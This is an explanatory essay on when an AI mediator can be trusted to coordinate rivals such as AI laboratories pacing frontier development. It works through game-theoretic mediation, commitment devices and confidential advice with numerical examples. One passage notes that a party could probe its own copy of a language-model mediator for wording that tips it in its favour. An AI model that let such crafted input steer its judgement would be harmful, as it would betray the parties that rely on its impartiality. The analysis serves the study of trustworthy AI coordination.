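# When an AI Mediator Can Be Trusted to Coordinate Rival Agents

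## What a mediator does and what it would mean to trust one

A mediator is a third party that helps agents with conflicting interests reach an outcome they could not reach alone. It may act for them, advise them or pass on information, but it cannot force any of them to take part. States and companies have long used human mediators, and game theorists have worked out in theory what a mediator can and cannot achieve. Both the practice and the theory are relevant to the newer possibility that an AI system could mediate between rival parties, whether those are states, companies or other AI systems.

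Two AI laboratories might both want to develop their models more slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Months earlier, one of the four, Anthropic, had written in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

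Neither laboratory can safely slow down first, because it would lose its lead to the other. Anthropic judged that a unilateral pause would change who is in front while accomplishing much less than a joint one. In the United States, even proposing a joint pause carries legal risk. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause agreed between competitors resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn under antitrust law without weighing the reasons for it. How much this risk should deter the laboratories is open to dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful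 forms of coordination would need government support.

### Temptation and hidden information

If the lawyers approve, two obstacles remain, and they call for different remedies. Each laboratory may be tempted to break the deal once the other has slowed down. Each may also hide or misstate what it knows, such as how far along its next model is. Anthropic described both obstacles, saying that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead and that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.

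Private information, which one party knows and the others do not, can prevent a deal even between parties that never break their word. Companies already use AI agents to negotiate purchases. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart has deployed agents built on large language models to negotiate minor contracts across thousands of suppliers, and similar vendors manage procurement negotiations for Boeing and BP. Suppose a supplier's agent knows that a shipment costs 60 to produce, and a buyer's agent knows that it is worth 100 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off. But an agent that opened with its true figure would invite the other to push for a price close to it. To get a better price, the supplier's agent might claim a cost of 90, and the buyer's agent a limit of 70. If both stick to their claims, they make no deal and lose a joint gain of 40.

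Game theory can describe the temptation to break a deal. In the definition that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz uses, a game gives each party a set of strategies, and every combination of strategies determines a payoff for each party. A payoff is a number that represents how much the party values the outcome, including everything it cares about. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party gains by deviating alone.

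The best-known game of temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. The table below uses the payoffs from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language models, and labels the moves with the laboratories' choices. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

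A laboratory that slows down loses 1 and gives the other 2. If B slows down, A gets 2 by slowing down too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had slowed down. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. When Tewolde and colleagues had six recent language models play this game and three similar ones, without any device to support cooperation, the models defected throughout.

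A promise made beforehand does not change the numbers in the table. Commitment means being bound to follow an announced rule even when breaking it would serve one's aims at that moment, and the laboratories lack it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. That description fits only if each laboratory would rather race alone than slow down together, and Anthropic's conditional offer suggests that it would prefer to slow down together. Suppose slowing down together were worth 3 to each laboratory and racing alone only 2. Mutual racing would still be a Nash equilibrium, but so would mutual slowing, and each laboratory's best choice would depend on what it expected the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Good evidence about the other's conduct can solve it, but would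 not change either player's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Which game two laboratories are in depends on preferences that only they know, and a laboratory that planned to race alone would have good reason to make the same conditional offer as a sincere one. The incentive to race and the privacy of each laboratory's preferences are separate obstacles in principle, but here the privacy makes it hard to tell how strong the incentive is.

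### Acting, advising and reporting

Mediators differ in what they do for the parties, and the differences decide which obstacle they can remove.

Some mediators act in place of the parties that choose to delegate to them. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stress that any party may refuse to delegate. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market with a mediator of this kind. If both sides of a trade delegate, the mediator executes it and neither side can cheat. If only one side delegates, the mediator follows a rule that the trading agents chose earlier by vote, and the other side can act as it likes. If neither delegates, they trade as usual with nothing to enforce the bargain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that cooperates for both parties when both delegate, and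 defects on behalf of the delegating party when only one does, can make it an equilibrium for both to delegate. This is known as a mediated equilibrium. To delegate, real laboratories would have to hand over control of something that matters, such as the computers on which they train new models.

Other mediators only give private advice. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015), a party can choose not to consult the mediator, misreport its own situation, or act against the mediator's recommendation. Such advice is stable when each party wants to follow its own recommendation as long as the others follow theirs, which is called a correlated equilibrium. Advice to slow down fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by racing whatever the other does. Advice can still help when the parties mainly need to avoid getting in each other's way, as when two haulage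 firms would both lose an hour by arriving at the same loading dock.

A mediator may also only report facts. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed come close to this. They are outside staff with employee-like access to a laboratory, who verify whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Such reports suit the assurance game. They can also help in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts for months, because a laboratory that learns of a rival's breach in time can speed up again. Fortune (2026) described a need to verify that a slowdown is really happening and a need to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A mediator that only reports can meet the first need but not the second.

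### Mediation and arbitration

An arbitrator hears a dispute and makes a binding ruling that courts will enforce. A mediator has no such power, whether it acts, advises or reports. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, says in its 2021 notes on mediation that a mediator has no authority to impose a solution and that the parties are usually free to end the process at any time. If the parties sign a settlement, it can bind them like other contracts, and an international convention now helps courts enforce such settlements across borders, but the settlement's force comes from the parties' own agreement. Many jurisdictions also bar a mediator from later serving as arbitrator or judge in the same dispute unless the parties consent. One likely reason is that people confide less in someone who may later rule against them.

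In game theory, a mediator cannot force a party to delegate, but a party that has delegated may be unable to reclaim its decision until the mediator has acted. Ivanov and colleagues made the length of this period adjustable in games that run over many steps. A party could withdraw at every step under the shortest setting but had to stay in for several steps under longer ones. Longer periods gave the mediator more power to raise the parties' total payoff. The freedom to leave, which commercial mediation treats as basic, can therefore limit what a mediator achieves when parties are tempted to gain at each other's expense.

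One proposal for the laboratories falls between mediation and arbitration. In a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Felstead discusses, each laboratory signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and triggers a pause when one fails. The auditor is like a mediator before anyone signs, because no laboratory has to take part. Once the laboratories sign, its findings bind them, which is closer to arbitration. Felstead thinks this scheme would be easier to defend in court than a direct pact between laboratories, but still open to challenge, because one firm's failed test would hold back another firm's products.

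### Four conditions for trust

A party deciding whether to rely on a mediator needs to establish that the mediator has or can elicit the information its task requires, that it is bound to follow its rule, that its interests are known and compatible with the task, and that the parties can check its conduct.

Asking the parties is often a poor way to get information. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of an auctioneer who asks bidders what an item is worth to them and then gives it free to whoever names the highest figure, so no bidder has a reason to answer truthfully. A rule is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each party's best choice when the others are truthful, and much of the theory of mediation is a search for such rules. Some mediators can also check what they are told. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* distinguishes a weak mediator, which depends on what the parties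 report, from a stronger one that can verify reports, so that a party can stay out but cannot lie if it takes part. A mediator between the two purchasing agents will usually be weak, because there is little evidence outside a firm of the highest price it would pay. A mediator between laboratories would at least have something to inspect, because training a large model uses a great deal of computing power.

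A mediator with good intentions can still have reason to break its commitments. Consider a mediator that aims only to maximise the total payoff and has announced that it will race on behalf of any laboratory that delegates alone. If A delegates while B stays out and races, keeping the rule gives each laboratory 1, for a total of 2. Breaking the rule and slowing A down gives A 0 and B 3, for a total of 3, so the mediator would do better by its own aim if it broke the rule at A's expense. If B can foresee this, it will stay out to get the 3, and if A can foresee that, it will not delegate in the first place. Ivanov and colleagues encountered a related problem when they trained mediators by trial and error. Mediators trained only to maximise welfare could leave the parties unwilling to delegate, and the researchers had to add constraints that took the parties' incentives into account.

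Commercial practice is less strict about a mediator's interests than the word "neutral" suggests. According to UNCITRAL, a mediator should normally have no professional or financial stake in the outcome and must disclose anything that could raise justifiable doubts about its impartiality. But the mediator may go ahead if the parties know of a conflict of interest and give informed consent. A mediator may even have a financial stake through a fee that depends on the outcome. Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid with an AI mediator for the AI laboratories, because the laboratories themselves are the companies best able to build one.

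Parties also want a mediator to be discreet, which makes its conduct harder to check. Mediators commonly meet each side in private, and the usual rules require them to keep what they learn confidential. A buyer's agent that hears from the mediator that "the supplier will not go below 85" cannot tell whether the supplier said so, the mediator guessed it, or the mediator wants the deal to close at 85.

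### What changes when the mediator is an AI system

Game theorists often assume that a mediator is committed to its plan and open about it. Tewolde and colleagues, for instance, study public mediators, where the parties know in advance the mediator's full plan for every situation. No human mediator can offer this. A person can explain a method and build a reputation for sticking to it, but the parties cannot inspect that person's judgement.

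Software can come much closer. The mediator in the simulated market follows a two-line rule, with one line for when both sides delegate and one for when only one side does. Any trader can read the rule before deciding whether to delegate. Each party can also run an exact copy of the program on the same inputs and compare the result with what the mediator did. The parties still have to make sure that the published program is the one actually running.

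A language model is also a program, and exact copies of it are just as easy to make. But its code mostly describes how to pass text through a very large set of numbers that the model acquired in training, so the parties can't learn from reading it what the model will do when a laboratory offers a clever excuse. Amodei lists how well people can see what a model is doing internally among the things that decide whether they keep control of it. Without that ability, the parties have to rely on testing. They can give their own copy of the mediator thousands of invented disputes, which is more than anyone could do with a diplomat, but the results cover only the cases they tried. A party can also use its copy to search for wording that tips the model in its favour.

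Many of the tasks rivals might want an AI mediator to do require judgement. For example, a two-line rule cannot settle whether a new training run breaks the terms of a slowdown or counts as routine maintenance. A designer can use the language model only to interpret the evidence and have a short, readable program take the final action. This reduces the part of the system that the parties cannot read, but the program will still act on whatever the model concludes.

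## Mediators that act for the agents who delegate to them

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, developed the standard model of a mediator that acts for the parties, which they had first presented at a conference in 2006. Each party can either send the mediator a message, which gives the mediator the right to play for it, or send nothing and play for itself. As Ivanov and colleagues restate the definition, a mediator consists of a list of possible messages for each party and, for every group of parties that might delegate, a rule that turns the group's messages into a probability distribution over its members' joint actions. The distribution can link their actions. For example, a mediator acting for two haulage firms could toss a coin to decide which firm sends its lorry to the north dock and which to the south dock.

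The mediator fixes all these rules before anyone decides whether to delegate. This creates a new game in which each party can either take one of its original actions or delegate. The mediator adds no rewards or fines, so payoffs still depend only on which original actions the parties take, or the mediator takes for them. The parties are in a mediated equilibrium if all of them delegate and none would gain by being the only one not to delegate.

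A minimal mediator accepts only one message, in effect "play for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that minimal mediators can achieve every mediated equilibrium that mediators with more possible messages can. Their model assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, so the parties have nothing else to tell the mediator.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

The table below shows the laboratories' prisoner's dilemma with a minimal mediator added. As before, the mediator slows both laboratories down if both delegate to it, and races on a laboratory's behalf if only that one delegates.

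| | B slows down | B races | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A delegates and B doesn't, the mediator races for A. So if B slows down without delegating, A gets 3 by delegating or racing and 2 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by delegating or racing and 0 by slowing down. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Delegating is never worse for A than racing or slowing down, and it is better than both when B also delegates. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. The same reasoning holds for B.

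The rule works because the mediator never slows A down unless it also controls B. A laboratory that delegates cannot end up slowing down alone, and it cannot race against a rival that the mediator has slowed down.

### Groups that leave together

A Nash equilibrium ensures only that no party can gain by deviating alone. In a mediated agreement among three or more parties, two of them might still gain by leaving together.

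In a strong equilibrium, no group of parties can jointly deviate in a way that makes every member better off while the others keep their strategies. A strong mediated equilibrium is a strong equilibrium of the mediated game in which everyone delegates. If a group stops delegating, the remaining parties continue to delegate, but the mediator can change how it acts for them to deter such deviations.

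Sometimes the parties who stay with the mediator are too weak to stop those who leave. In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia give an example in which five voters choose among four options, and the option with the most first-place votes wins. Two voters like option a best. The other three each have a different favourite and all rank a last. If everyone votes sincerely, a wins with two votes. If one voter leaves the mediator, it casts the other four votes for the option that voter likes least. But if the three who rank a last leave together and all vote for b, they have a majority, and the mediator cannot stop them with the two votes it still controls.

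In that example b would be a stable choice, because no majority prefers anything else to it. Other electorates have no stable choice. Suppose one voter ranks the options a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two voters prefer c to a, two prefer a to b, and two prefer b to c. Whichever option the mediator picks, two voters can leave and elect an option they both prefer. Peleg and Procaccia proved more generally that an outcome is stable against groups only if no group can force another outcome that it prefers.

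### When a mediator can reach the best total

In a symmetric game, all parties have the same actions, and if any two swap actions, they swap payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game has a mediated equilibrium with the highest total payoff that any combination of actions can produce.

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, illustrates the technique with ten computing jobs, each of which can run on either of two machines. A job on the first machine always has a cost of 1.1. A job on the second has no cost unless all ten jobs run there, in which case each has a cost of 1. Every owner prefers the second machine whatever the others do, so all ten jobs run on it, at a total cost of 10. A mediator can instead assign one job at random to the first machine and the other nine to the second, which reduces the total cost to 1.1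 and each owner's expected cost to 0.11. If one owner doesn't delegate, the mediator puts the other nine jobs on the second machine, so that owner's cost is at least 1.

The same method works for symmetric games with finitely many actions. The mediator picks the combination of actions with the highest total payoff and assigns the roles at random, so every party expects an equal share. If one party stays out, the mediator has the others play a symmetric Nash equilibrium, which every such game has if parties may randomise. The outsider then gets at most the equilibrium payoff, which cannot exceed an equal share of the highest total.

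Without symmetry, the mediator may have no threat strong enough. In another example from Davis and colleagues, one party has a job of size 1 and the other a job of size about 2.41. Each job's delay equals the total load on the fast machine, or 3.83 times the load on the slow one. The best arrangement puts the small job on the slow machine and the large job on the fast one, for a total delay, weighted by job size, of 9.66. Putting both on the fast machine raises the total to 11.66. But the small job's owner refuses the best arrangement, which gives that job a delay of 3.83. If the owner stays out and uses the fast machine, the worst the mediator can do is put the large job there too, making the small job's delay 3.41. Lotteries over arrangements do not help, and the best mediated equilibrium has a total weighted delay about 1.21 times the optimum. Davis and colleagues proved that this is the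 worst possible ratio for two parties when delays grow in proportion to load, but left the worst ratio for more than two parties open.

The small party in this example is hard to threaten because it has little to lose. The same could be true of a laboratory. If a mediator asked one laboratory to bear most of the burden of a slowdown, it would need a threat that made refusing to take part even worse for that laboratory, and the laboratory's rivals might be unable to carry out such a threat.

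### Seeing messages and seeing actions

The mediators described so far need to know who has delegated, but not what the other parties are doing. Peleg and Procaccia call these simple mediators. Their informed mediators also see the actions of the parties that didn't delegate. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz introduced a family of mediators that differ in how much they observe in *Routing Mediators*. The name comes from computer networks, where a router sees the messages that pass through it. A fully informed routing mediator offers a contract that specifies how it will act for those who sign, for every combination of actions the others might take.

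The difference matters even in simple games such as the assurance game, in which each laboratory gets 3 if both slow down, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Suppose B slows down without delegating. If A delegates to a simple mediator that races for any laboratory that delegates alone, A gets only 2. A would get 3 by slowing down itself, so delegating is no longer weakly dominant. A routing mediator can observe that B has slowed down and do the same for A. If it races only when it observes B racing, and slows both down when both delegate, delegating is weakly dominant again.

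A simple mediator also has to choose a punishment that works whatever a non-delegating party does, while an informed one can fit the punishment to the action it observes. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz used this to extend the positive results for symmetric games to what they call minimally fair games. In these games all parties have the same actions, and any two that choose the same action get the same payoff, though parties may differ in how they affect the others. In every such game, an informed routing mediator can turn the outcome that is best for the worst-off party into a strong equilibrium.

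Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, set a harder test. Delegating must be the right choice for every group whatever everyone else does, meaning that no group ever has a joint alternative that is better for all its members. A simple mediator passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma, but they argue that this is in a sense the only game where one does. Informed mediators pass it in some further classes of games but fail in general in others, including zero-sum games, where one party's gain is always the other's loss, and the problem of sharing machines among jobs. An informed mediator that can also promise payments can pass the test in every minimally fair game, and it never has to pay as long as everyone delegates.

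A mediator for AI laboratories could easily know which laboratories had signed up. To act as a routing mediator, it would also have to see what a laboratory outside the agreement was training before choosing for those inside, or be able to change its choice soon after finding out.

### The cost of punishing those who stay out

A mediator that relies on threats must know which outcomes the parties prefer and which actions would hurt a party that stays out. It must also be committed to carrying out the threat even if that hurts the parties that delegated. Peleg and Procaccia give an example in which three voters rank five options, and a first place earns 4 points, a second 3, and so on down to 0. Option b wins if all three report their true rankings. The first voter can make its favourite, a, win by falsely ranking b last. A mediator that votes for the other two can deter this by threatening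 to rank e first on both their ballots, which would make e win. But all three voters like e least, so once the first voter has lied, the other two would be better off if the mediator let a win.

If the first voter believes the threat, the mediator never has to carry it out. The threat causes problems when somebody stays out anyway, through error, distrust or ignorance of the rule. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a restaurant-booking platform that follows the harshest version of the rule. If one customer books independently, the platform sends all the others to the same restaurant to crowd that customer out, and most of them go without dinner.

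They propose a gentler rule. Each party submits an action and states whether it delegates. If fewer than two parties delegate, all the submitted actions stand. Otherwise the mediator holds the non-delegating parties' actions fixed and chooses actions for the delegating parties. It picks the combination that gives them the highest total payoff while leaving each of them at least as well off as the submitted actions would. They call this a Pareto mediator, after the economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Its guarantee, however, covers only those who delegate.

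If both laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma delegate and submit "race", the submitted actions would give them 1 each, so the mediator slows both down, which gives them 2 each. If both delegate but A submits "race" and B submits "slow down", the submitted actions would give A 3. No other combination gives A as much, so the mediator changes nothing. A laboratory that delegates should therefore submit "race" to protect itself.

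With two parties, delegating to a Pareto mediator is weakly dominant in every game, meaning that a party never does worse by delegating an action than by playing it directly. If the other party doesn't delegate, the outcome is the same either way, and if both delegate, the mediator's rule ensures that neither ends up worse off. McAleer and colleagues also proved that when both parties delegate in an equilibrium without randomised actions, their total payoff is at least as high as in any such equilibrium of the original game.

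The guarantee is weaker with three parties, because it is measured against what the submitted actions would have produced, not what a party could get by staying out. Suppose three firms can each keep 1 or put it into a shared safety project, and each contribution yields 0.6 to every firm. Each firm has 1 if all keep their money and 1.8 if all contribute. If all three delegate and submit "keep", the Pareto mediator has them all contribute. But one firm can do better by staying out and keeping its money. The mediator will still have the other two contribute, since that gives them 1.2 each instead of 1, and the firm outside gets 2.2. A punishing mediator would make the other two keep their money, leaving the firm outside with 1, so that firm would rather join. The Pareto mediator is safer to delegate to because it doesn't punish firms that stay out, but this also lets them benefit from the agreement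 without joining it.

McAleer and colleagues compared the two mediators in simulations with agents that learned by trial and error. In games with random payoffs, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator when there were two agents with two actions each. It did worse as the number of agents or actions grew, and with many actions very few agents delegated to it. In a game where agents gain only if they choose each other as partners, the Pareto mediator did better than both the punishing mediator and no mediator, and its advantage grew with the number of agents. In a multi-step game where agents must clean a river to keep apples growing, the agents always delegated to the Pareto mediator.

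Another experiment used a restaurant game built from Yelp reviews, in which the mediator had only estimates of the diners' tastes. When the estimates were poor, the agents stopped delegating and did about as well as they would have without a mediator. This was better than they would have done under a planner with the same estimates and full control.

These tests put the punishing mediator at a disadvantage because agents that explore at random rarely all delegate at once, so it spends much of its time punishing. Parties that could read the rule and reason about it might all delegate from the start. But a party unsure whether the others will delegate has good reason to prefer the Pareto mediator.

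### What delegation can support in general

Tewolde and colleagues state a general theorem that covers mediation and three other devices for supporting cooperation. It applies to any game with finitely many parties and actions. If every party strictly prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the game, some mediator can make the payoffs from that combination achievable in equilibrium.

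The mediator announces that it will play the preferred combination if everyone delegates, and that if anyone stays out, it will play the old equilibrium on behalf of those who did delegate. A party that stays out alone then faces rivals playing their parts in the old equilibrium. By the definition of a Nash equilibrium, that party can get at most its old payoff, which is lower than what it would get by delegating. This threat is milder than the harshest punishment because it only returns the parties to a situation that could have arisen without a mediator.

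An intermediary can support more outcomes if it can punish parties that stay out, according to *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026). With punishment, it can support any pattern of play that gives each party at least the payoff that the others cannot stop it from getting. Without punishment, each party must be willing to delegate even though the others would act the same way if it left. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual racing meets this condition, because in any other outcome some laboratory could gain by leaving and racing while the others' behaviour stayed the same. A mediator therefore cannot prevent mutual racing there unless it can change what it does for A when B leaves.

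The theorem shows that all the parties can delegate in equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. If no party delegates and all play the old equilibrium, a party that switches to delegating gains nothing, because the mediator will play the same strategy the party was already playing. Mutual racing is therefore still an equilibrium of the mediated prisoner's dilemma, as the middle cell of the table shows.

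In that game, a laboratory loses nothing by delegating. Any drawback to delegating changes this, such as a fee, a risk of leaks or doubt about the mediator. Suppose delegating lowers a laboratory's payoff by 0.1. A laboratory that delegates alone now gets 0.9, while one that races against a racing rival gets 1. If B delegates with probability p and otherwise races, A gets 1 by racing and an average of 0.9 + p by delegating, so it should delegate only if p is more than 10 per cent. The mediator makes the game easier to solve by removing the temptation to race when the other laboratory would hold back, but each laboratory must still think the other is likely enough to delegate.

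### Commitments without a mediator

Parties can sometimes achieve the same outcomes by binding themselves. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies games in which each of two parties may hand its decision to a device that responds to the other party's device. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is weakly dominant, for the same reason that delegating to the mediator was.

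The devices must respond to each other's instructions, not to each other's final actions. Otherwise they can contradict each other, as when two shops each promise to charge 50 dollars less than the other. With that restriction, Kalai and colleagues proved that suitable devices can support every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each party at least what the other cannot stop it from getting, even though both parties remain free to play without a device. Game theorists call such results folk theorems.

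Some of these payoffs require a lottery. In one of their games, two parties can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight, and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gives way would give each an average of 5, but one party might not trust the other to toss the coin. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, shows how two devices can run the lottery without a trusted third party. Each party's device names a lottery and contains a random number between 0 and 1. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. Neither party can bias the result as long as the other's number is random. If the devices name different lotteries, each plays a fallback action that its owner chose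 to limit the other party's payoff.

The designer of this system needs to know the parties' possible actions but not their payoffs, because the parties choose the target themselves. A mediator that picks the outcome for them needs more information. But the two parties must settle on the same lottery, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge takes substantial coordination. A mediator that announces one rule gives them an obvious target. With more than two parties, the designer must also decide which devices can see which others.

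Like the theorem about mediators, the folk theorem allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018, preliminary draft) contrasts the folk theorem with a proof that a well-designed commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome is better for everyone.

All these results assume that the parties know one another's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the approach to private information. Conditional commitments then support only payoffs that are also incentive compatible, because binding the parties' actions does not remove their reason to lie. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets a party's device disclose its private information on condition that the other party's device does something in return. This makes some efficient outcomes achievable that incentive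 compatibility would otherwise rule out, but only if a party can credibly disclose its information.

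## Mediators that only give private advice

Some rivals, especially states deciding whether to fight, would never delegate control of their decisions to a mediator. A mediator can instead advise each party in private and leave every decision to the parties. It then takes no action of its own that it could use as a threat. It influences each party through what that party can and cannot infer from the advice.

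### Correlated advice in the game of chicken

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. The usual illustration is the game of chicken. The two laboratories would be in a game of chicken if the worst outcome for each came about when both raced, for instance because that made a serious accident likely.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
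| **A races** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each laboratory wants to race if the other slows down, which earns it 7 instead of 6, and to slow down if the other races, which earns it 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which one laboratory races and the other slows down. In a third equilibrium, each laboratory independently slows down with probability 2/3. Slowing down and racing then both give an average of about 4.67, so neither laboratory can gain by changing its odds, but one time in nine both race and get nothing.

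A mediator can rule out that disaster by picking one of the other three cells, each with probability 1/3, and telling each laboratory only its own part. If the mediator advises A to race, A can infer that B's advice is to slow down, so A gets 7 by following the advice and 6 by ignoring it. If the mediator advises A to slow down, B's advice is equally likely to be either action, so A expects 4 from slowing down and 3.5 from racing. Following the advice is best in both cases, and each laboratory averages 5.

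This works only if the advice stays private. If A found out that the mediator had advised both to slow down, A would race. A public coin toss to decide who races would need no secrecy, but would give each laboratory an average of only 4.5.

The mediator can do a little better by advising both laboratories to slow down half the time and advising only one to race the rest of the time, choosing each equally often. That raises the average payoff to 5.25, the most that any advice can achieve in this game. But a laboratory advised to slow down expects exactly the same payoff, about 4.67, whether it slows down or races. If it suspects even slightly that the other laboratory might slow down when advised to race, it does better by racing.

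### Private information and the revelation principle

In chicken, everyone knows the payoffs, and the mediator only has to pick an outcome at random. When the parties have private information, the mediator must ask them for it before giving advice. It could do this in countless ways, such as asking several rounds of questions, making tentative proposals or going back and forth between the parties.

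The revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson extended to this setting in 1982, makes the search for a good procedure manageable. A mediator can achieve the outcome of any equilibrium of any procedure by asking each party once, in private, for its information and then recommending an action. It can do this under a rule that makes it best for each party to be honest and follow the recommendation if the others do.

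To see why, imagine a new mediator that knows how each party would have behaved in the old procedure. It asks for the parties' private information, works out which messages they would have sent, runs the old procedure on those messages and tells each party the action it would have chosen. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the old procedure by behaving as if its information were different, so the old behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. The same argument applies to a party that ignores the recommendation, whether or not it lied first.

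Direct talks can never achieve more than the best mediator, because a mediator could always pass on every message unchanged. Whether the mediator can achieve more depends on confidentiality. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) explains Myerson's argument that a mediator can persuade the parties to reveal their true strength and still make recommendations that leave each unsure how strong the other is. Parties that talk directly cannot do this, because each hears whatever the other admits.

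### A mediator between rivals of unknown strength

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) used this idea to work out the best possible mediator for two rivals on the brink of war. The version below uses the numbers from a later experiment by Casella and colleagues.

Two parties dispute a prize worth 1. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the party itself knows which. War shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong party that fights a weak one takes all of what remains, while two parties of equal strength each expect 0.35.

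Two parties that knew each other's strength would have no reason to fight. Equally strong parties could split the prize in half, and a strong party could take 0.7 and leave a weak one 0.3. Without that knowledge, an equal split for everyone fails because a strong party expects 0.525 from fighting a rival of unknown strength, more than the 0.5 it would get by settling. A settlement based only on what the parties claimed would also fail, because a weak party would gain 0.2 by claiming to be strong, whether its rival was weak or strong.

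The best mediator hears each party's report in private and follows this rule:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 0.7 for the strong party and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Recommends an equal split with probability 1/2, and otherwise walks out |

The parties fight if the mediator walks out or if either of them refuses the recommendation.

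A weak party gains nothing by lying about its strength if its rival is honest and accepts what the mediator recommends. The rival is equally likely to be weak or strong. If the weak party tells the truth, it gets 0.5 against a weak rival. Against a strong one, it gets 0.3 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8, an average of 0.375. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.4375. If it claims to be strong, it averages 0.625 against a weak rival. Against a strong one, it gets 0.5 half the time and nothing the other half, when the mediator walks out and leaves it to fight, so it averages 0.25. Its expected payoff is again 0.4375.

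If the mediator recommends 0.7 for a strong party that has reported honestly, the rival must be weak, and fighting would also bring 0.7. If the mediator recommends half, the party can't tell which kind of rival it faces. Out of 16 strong parties, on average 8 meet a strong rival, and the mediator recommends half to 4 of them. The other 8 meet a weak rival, and the mediator recommends half to 3 of those. So when a strong party is offered half, the chance that its rival is also strong is 4/7. Fighting would bring it 0.35 with probability 4/7 and 0.7 with probability 3/7, which averages exactly 0.5, so the party is just willing to accept.

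If everyone is honest and accepts, war breaks out only when two strong parties meet and the mediator walks out. The chance of that is 1/4 times 1/2, so the probability of peace is 7/8.

Confidentiality accounts for part of this. If the mediator's recommendations had to reveal the rival's strength, it would always recommend 0.7 and 0.3 to an unequal pair. Weak parties would then gain more by claiming to be strong. To deter this, the mediator would have to walk out on four in five strong pairs instead of half of them, and the probability of peace would fall to 0.8. Honest direct talks can reach the same probability in theory, but only if the parties let a public lottery send them to war as often as the mediator would have walked out.

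Hörner and colleagues also compared the mediator with an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement on parties that have agreed to take part. An arbitrator could always give a strong party 0.625 against a weak one. Once the strong party knew its rival was weak, it would rather fight, but it would already be bound. The mediator cannot bind the strong party, but its lottery between 0.7 and an equal split also gives that party 0.625 on average, and the party accepts either result. Hörner and colleagues proved that in their model the best mediator achieves peace as often as the best arbitrator.

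A strong party expects 0.525 with the mediator, the same as from fighting straight away, so the whole benefit of avoiding war goes to the weak parties. A small fee or a fear of leaks would be enough to keep strong parties from coming.

### Why some talks must fail

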